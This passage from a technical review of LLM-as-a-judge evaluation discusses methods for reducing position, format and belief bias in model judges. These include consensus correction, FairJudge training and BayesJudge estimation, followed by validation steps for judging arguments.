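The network is trained without human labels. It learns adjustments that bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all the judges' ordinary Elo ratings. The team trained it on 500 prompts, then applied it to 100 new ones that had human preference data. The spread between judges fell by 63%, and their average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

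The simple consensus (the average of the judges' unadjusted ratings) did even better, with a correlation of 0.89 with the human rankings. Anyone who can run all ten judges would do better to average their ratings than to use one adjusted judge. UDA's practical advantage is that it could improve a single judge after training. All these correlations are based on only ten ranked models, so they are quite uncertain.

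Judges can agree more with each other and still match human rankings less well. When Zhang and colleagues removed the information about the judge's own answer, the spread between judges fell even further, by 66%, but the correlation with human rankings dropped to 0.51, well below the 0.65 without any correction.

### When every judge has the same bias

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reinforce a bias that most judges share. Their simplified model of the correction shows why. If judge *k* has error *e*<sub>k</sub> and the average error is *ē*, the error afterwards is

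α*e*<sub>k</sub> + (1 − α)*ē*

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose three judges rate an argument for speed cameras and α is 0.25.

| Errors in the three ratings | Before | After | Average size before | Average size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed biases | −60, 0, +60 | −15, 0, +15 | 40 | 10 |
| Shared bias | +40, +60, +80 | +55, +60, +65 | 60 | 60 |

The spread falls by 75% in both cases. The errors shrink by the same proportion when the biases are opposed, but when all three judges overrate the argument, the average error stays the same and the most accurate judge becomes less accurate. The paper's theorem guarantees only that the total error will not rise, and it does not rise in the second case either.

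Shared biases are common enough to be a practical concern. All five judges in Soumik's study preferred formatted text to some degree, and all 12 models with published figures in Zahraei's study rated a bare denial of a harmful claim above the claim itself. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, found that all 14 models it tested were too agreeable. They recognised valid feedback more than 96% of the time but were much worse at rejecting invalid feedback.

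Human labels can help because they provide a standard from outside the group of judges. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a correction that estimates how often each judge accepts valid items and rejects invalid ones. With five human-labelled datasets, the correction cut the maximum error to 1.2%, half that of the best 14-model ensemble.

The principle is simple. Suppose comparison with people shows that a judge approves 96% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones. If it approves 85.2% of a new collection, the estimated share of sound arguments is

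(0.852 − 0.60) / (0.96 − 0.60) = 0.70

This corrects the total but not the individual verdicts, so a teacher still would not know which essays the judge had wrongly approved. It also assumes the judge's error rates are the same in the new collection. Belief bias makes that assumption doubtful for arguments, because a judge may be biased about gun control but not about speed cameras.

*When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) suggests giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. This prevents several near-copies from outvoting an independent judge, but it can't remove a bias that every judge has. If the weights depended only on raw agreement, they would also penalise two accurate judges for both being right.

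### Training a judge to be fair

A developer can also train the judge itself to ignore irrelevant features. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, did this with small Qwen3-VL models in three stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning uses judgements that follow an explicit rubric and give reasons.
2. DPO uses pairs of judgements on the same item. The preferred judgement follows the rubric despite changes in order, length or format, while the rejected one shows a bias.
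3. In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several judgements and receives a reward for each. Training makes judgements with above-average rewards more likely. The aim is to make the model's scores and comparisons agree.

In the third stage, the strength of the training signal for each judgement is

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four judgements earn rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0, the signals are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Yang's team then removed each stage in turn to measure its contribution. The table shows agreement with reference verdicts on general answers. People gave the PandaLM verdicts, and the other benchmark comes from the same data pipeline as FairJudge's training set.

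| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | PandaLM | FairJudge benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.6% | 66.4% |
| All three stages | 76.8% | 71.5% |
| Without supervised fine-tuning | 74.1% | 68.6% |
| Without DPO | 75.7% | 68.2% |
| Without GRPO | 74.5% | 68.9% |

The full training improved the judge, and every stage contributed. The judge's scores and comparisons agreed on 65.5% of items, up from 60.6% before training, but it still contradicted itself on about a third. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger general model, reached 53.8% agreement.

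The evidence that training reduces the judge's bias is indirect. The published results do not show how often the trained judge changes its verdict when the answers are swapped or one is lengthened. DPO, the stage meant to remove such biases, raised agreement on PandaLM by 1.1 points, but agreement can rise for reasons other than reduced bias.

The reward in FairJudge's third stage depends on whether each comparison matches reference scores, not the model's own scores. The model's scores and comparisons may therefore agree more just because both became more accurate. According to the paper's appendix, the preferred judgements in DPO came from a stronger model. If that model rates arguments by their conclusions, FairJudge could learn to do the same, since none of the changes to order, length or format would expose this bias.

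### Estimating position bias

Swapping and averaging remove position bias without showing how large it is. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, estimate it as part of a statistical model that also includes the quirks of human raters. For each pair of texts, θ is the strength of the preference for text A, and τ sets how likely a tie is. Each LLM judge has a position bias β. The judge's probabilities for A, a tie and B are then in the proportions

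A shown first: *e*<sup>θ+β</sup> : *e*<sup>τ</sup> : *e*<sup>−θ−β</sup>

A shown second: *e*<sup>θ−β</sup> : *e*<sup>τ</sup> : *e*<sup>−θ+β</sup>

Let ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the logarithms of the odds of choosing A over B in the two orders. Then

θ = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) / 4 and β = (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) / 4

Suppose a judge prefers the crash figures to the Elm Street story by 4 to 1 when the figures come first, and by 1 to 1 when they come second. Then θ and β are both about 0.35. Without position bias, the odds would be *e*<sup>2θ</sup>, or 2 to 1. If the judge saw only one order, we couldn't tell a strong preference from a strong position bias.

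For each human rater, the model estimates a table of how often their label differs from their underlying verdict. It updates these estimates as new judgements arrive. It gives a probability for each of A, B and a tie instead of a single label.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that raters must have the option of a tie. When raters have to choose, an even split can mean that they all think the two arguments are equal, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Bamberger's study of arguments about plastics forced raters to choose, so its data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

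In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, the method estimated a bias of 1.40 for a judge with a built-in preference for the first position and 0.01 for an unbiased one. The team also tested it on pairs of news summaries by using it to predict one person's hidden labels.

| Method | Experts' labels predicted | Crowd workers' labels predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.8% | 64.7% |
| BayesJudge, without LLM verdicts | 43.7% | 68.9% |
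| BayesJudge, without the other people's labels | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| BayesJudge, with both | 65.3% | 42.3% |

Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts made the predictions much better for experts and much worse for crowd workers, so the method doesn't find a single verdict that everyone should accept. An estimate closer to the experts may be an improvement when judging an argument's cogency, but it could be a loss when judging its effectiveness with a general audience. The model's uncertainty correlated moderately (0.40) with disagreement between people, so it could help to decide which pairs need more human ratings.

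BayesJudge models only position bias in LLM judges. A judge's belief biases it toward the same argument in either order, so this bias ends up in θ along with quality. The table for each human rater has a related weakness, because it assumes that the rater's errors do not depend on the item. This is false for someone who overrates arguments for speed cameras and underrates those against them. Enough raters without the judge's belief could still move the estimate in the right direction.

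### Validating a judge of arguments

No remedy here reliably removes belief bias, so anyone who uses an LLM to judge arguments needs to test for it separately. General validation procedures are a good starting point. *Reliability without Validity* proposes five steps:

1. Report agreement with people as kappa or alpha, not just as a percentage.
2. Judge every pair in both orders.
3. Repeat each judgement at least three times at temperature 0, with stored answers switched off.
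4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

Google published similar guidance in October 2026, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). The guidance recommends checking whether repeated scores are stable, using more than one judge, and comparing judges with human experts using a measure corrected for chance. Without that correction, a judge that approves everything would look accurate on a test set of mostly sound arguments.

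Google also suggests using a separate evaluator for each criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. Dhole and colleagues instead put all 15 dimensions into one prompt, with fairly good results. Comparing the two designs on the same arguments would show which is better.

Neither procedure tests for belief. The version below adds such a test and adapts the other steps to arguments. "Tested" means a study used the step to find or measure a fault. The studies tested the steps separately, so combining them is an inference.

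| Step | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Have several people rate each pair on one named dimension, with ties allowed | Need for ties proved; number of raters inferred from people's low agreement |
| Agreement | Compare the judge's kappa with individual people to their kappa with each other | Tested on debate speeches |
| Repeats | Run each prompt at least three times, with independent random draws | Tested on general answers |
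| Order | Swap the arguments, then count the changed verdicts and their direction | Tested on general answers |
| Wording | Use several prompts with the same meaning | Tested on general answers |
| Belief | Compare matched arguments for opposite conclusions | Tested on short arguments, essays and debates |
| Known faults | Delete a key premise, widen a claim, or add words without reasons | Overreaching claims tested in science; the rest inferred for arguments |
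| Second collection | Repeat the tests on another kind of argument | Tested on general answers; inferred for arguments |
| Second judge | Add a model from another developer and have people read the disagreements | Google's advice; inferred for arguments |

Some steps need more care with arguments than with general answers. The repeats should use the same temperature the judge will use in practice, and the separate step for wording matters most at a temperature of 0. Testing with known faults takes the place of a benchmark with correct answers. Nobody can say what score the camera argument deserves, but its cogency score should fall if someone deletes its only evidence.

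The 0.10 limit for position bias is also fairly generous. A judge just below it can favour the first argument in almost 60% of its verdicts, which could decide many close debates if each is judged in only one order.

For the belief test, someone could write two arguments with the same structure and amount of detail. One would say that crashes fell on twelve streets with cameras, and the other would say that they rose and draw the opposite conclusion. The prompt should ask whether the figures, if true, would justify the conclusion, because a judge may have good reasons to doubt one set of figures. People should first confirm that the two arguments are equally good on this criterion. The average gap between the judge's scores over many such pairs, each presented in both orders, then estimates its belief bias.

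Sample size limits what these tests can show. If a swap changes 10% of verdicts on 200 pairs, the margin of error is about four percentage points. A judge that catches all 100 planted faults could still miss up to about 3% of similar ones.

If the judge fails the belief test, running it more times or swapping the order of the arguments will not help. The user could then have the judge compare only arguments on the same side, though this is untested, or have people compare arguments from opposing sides.
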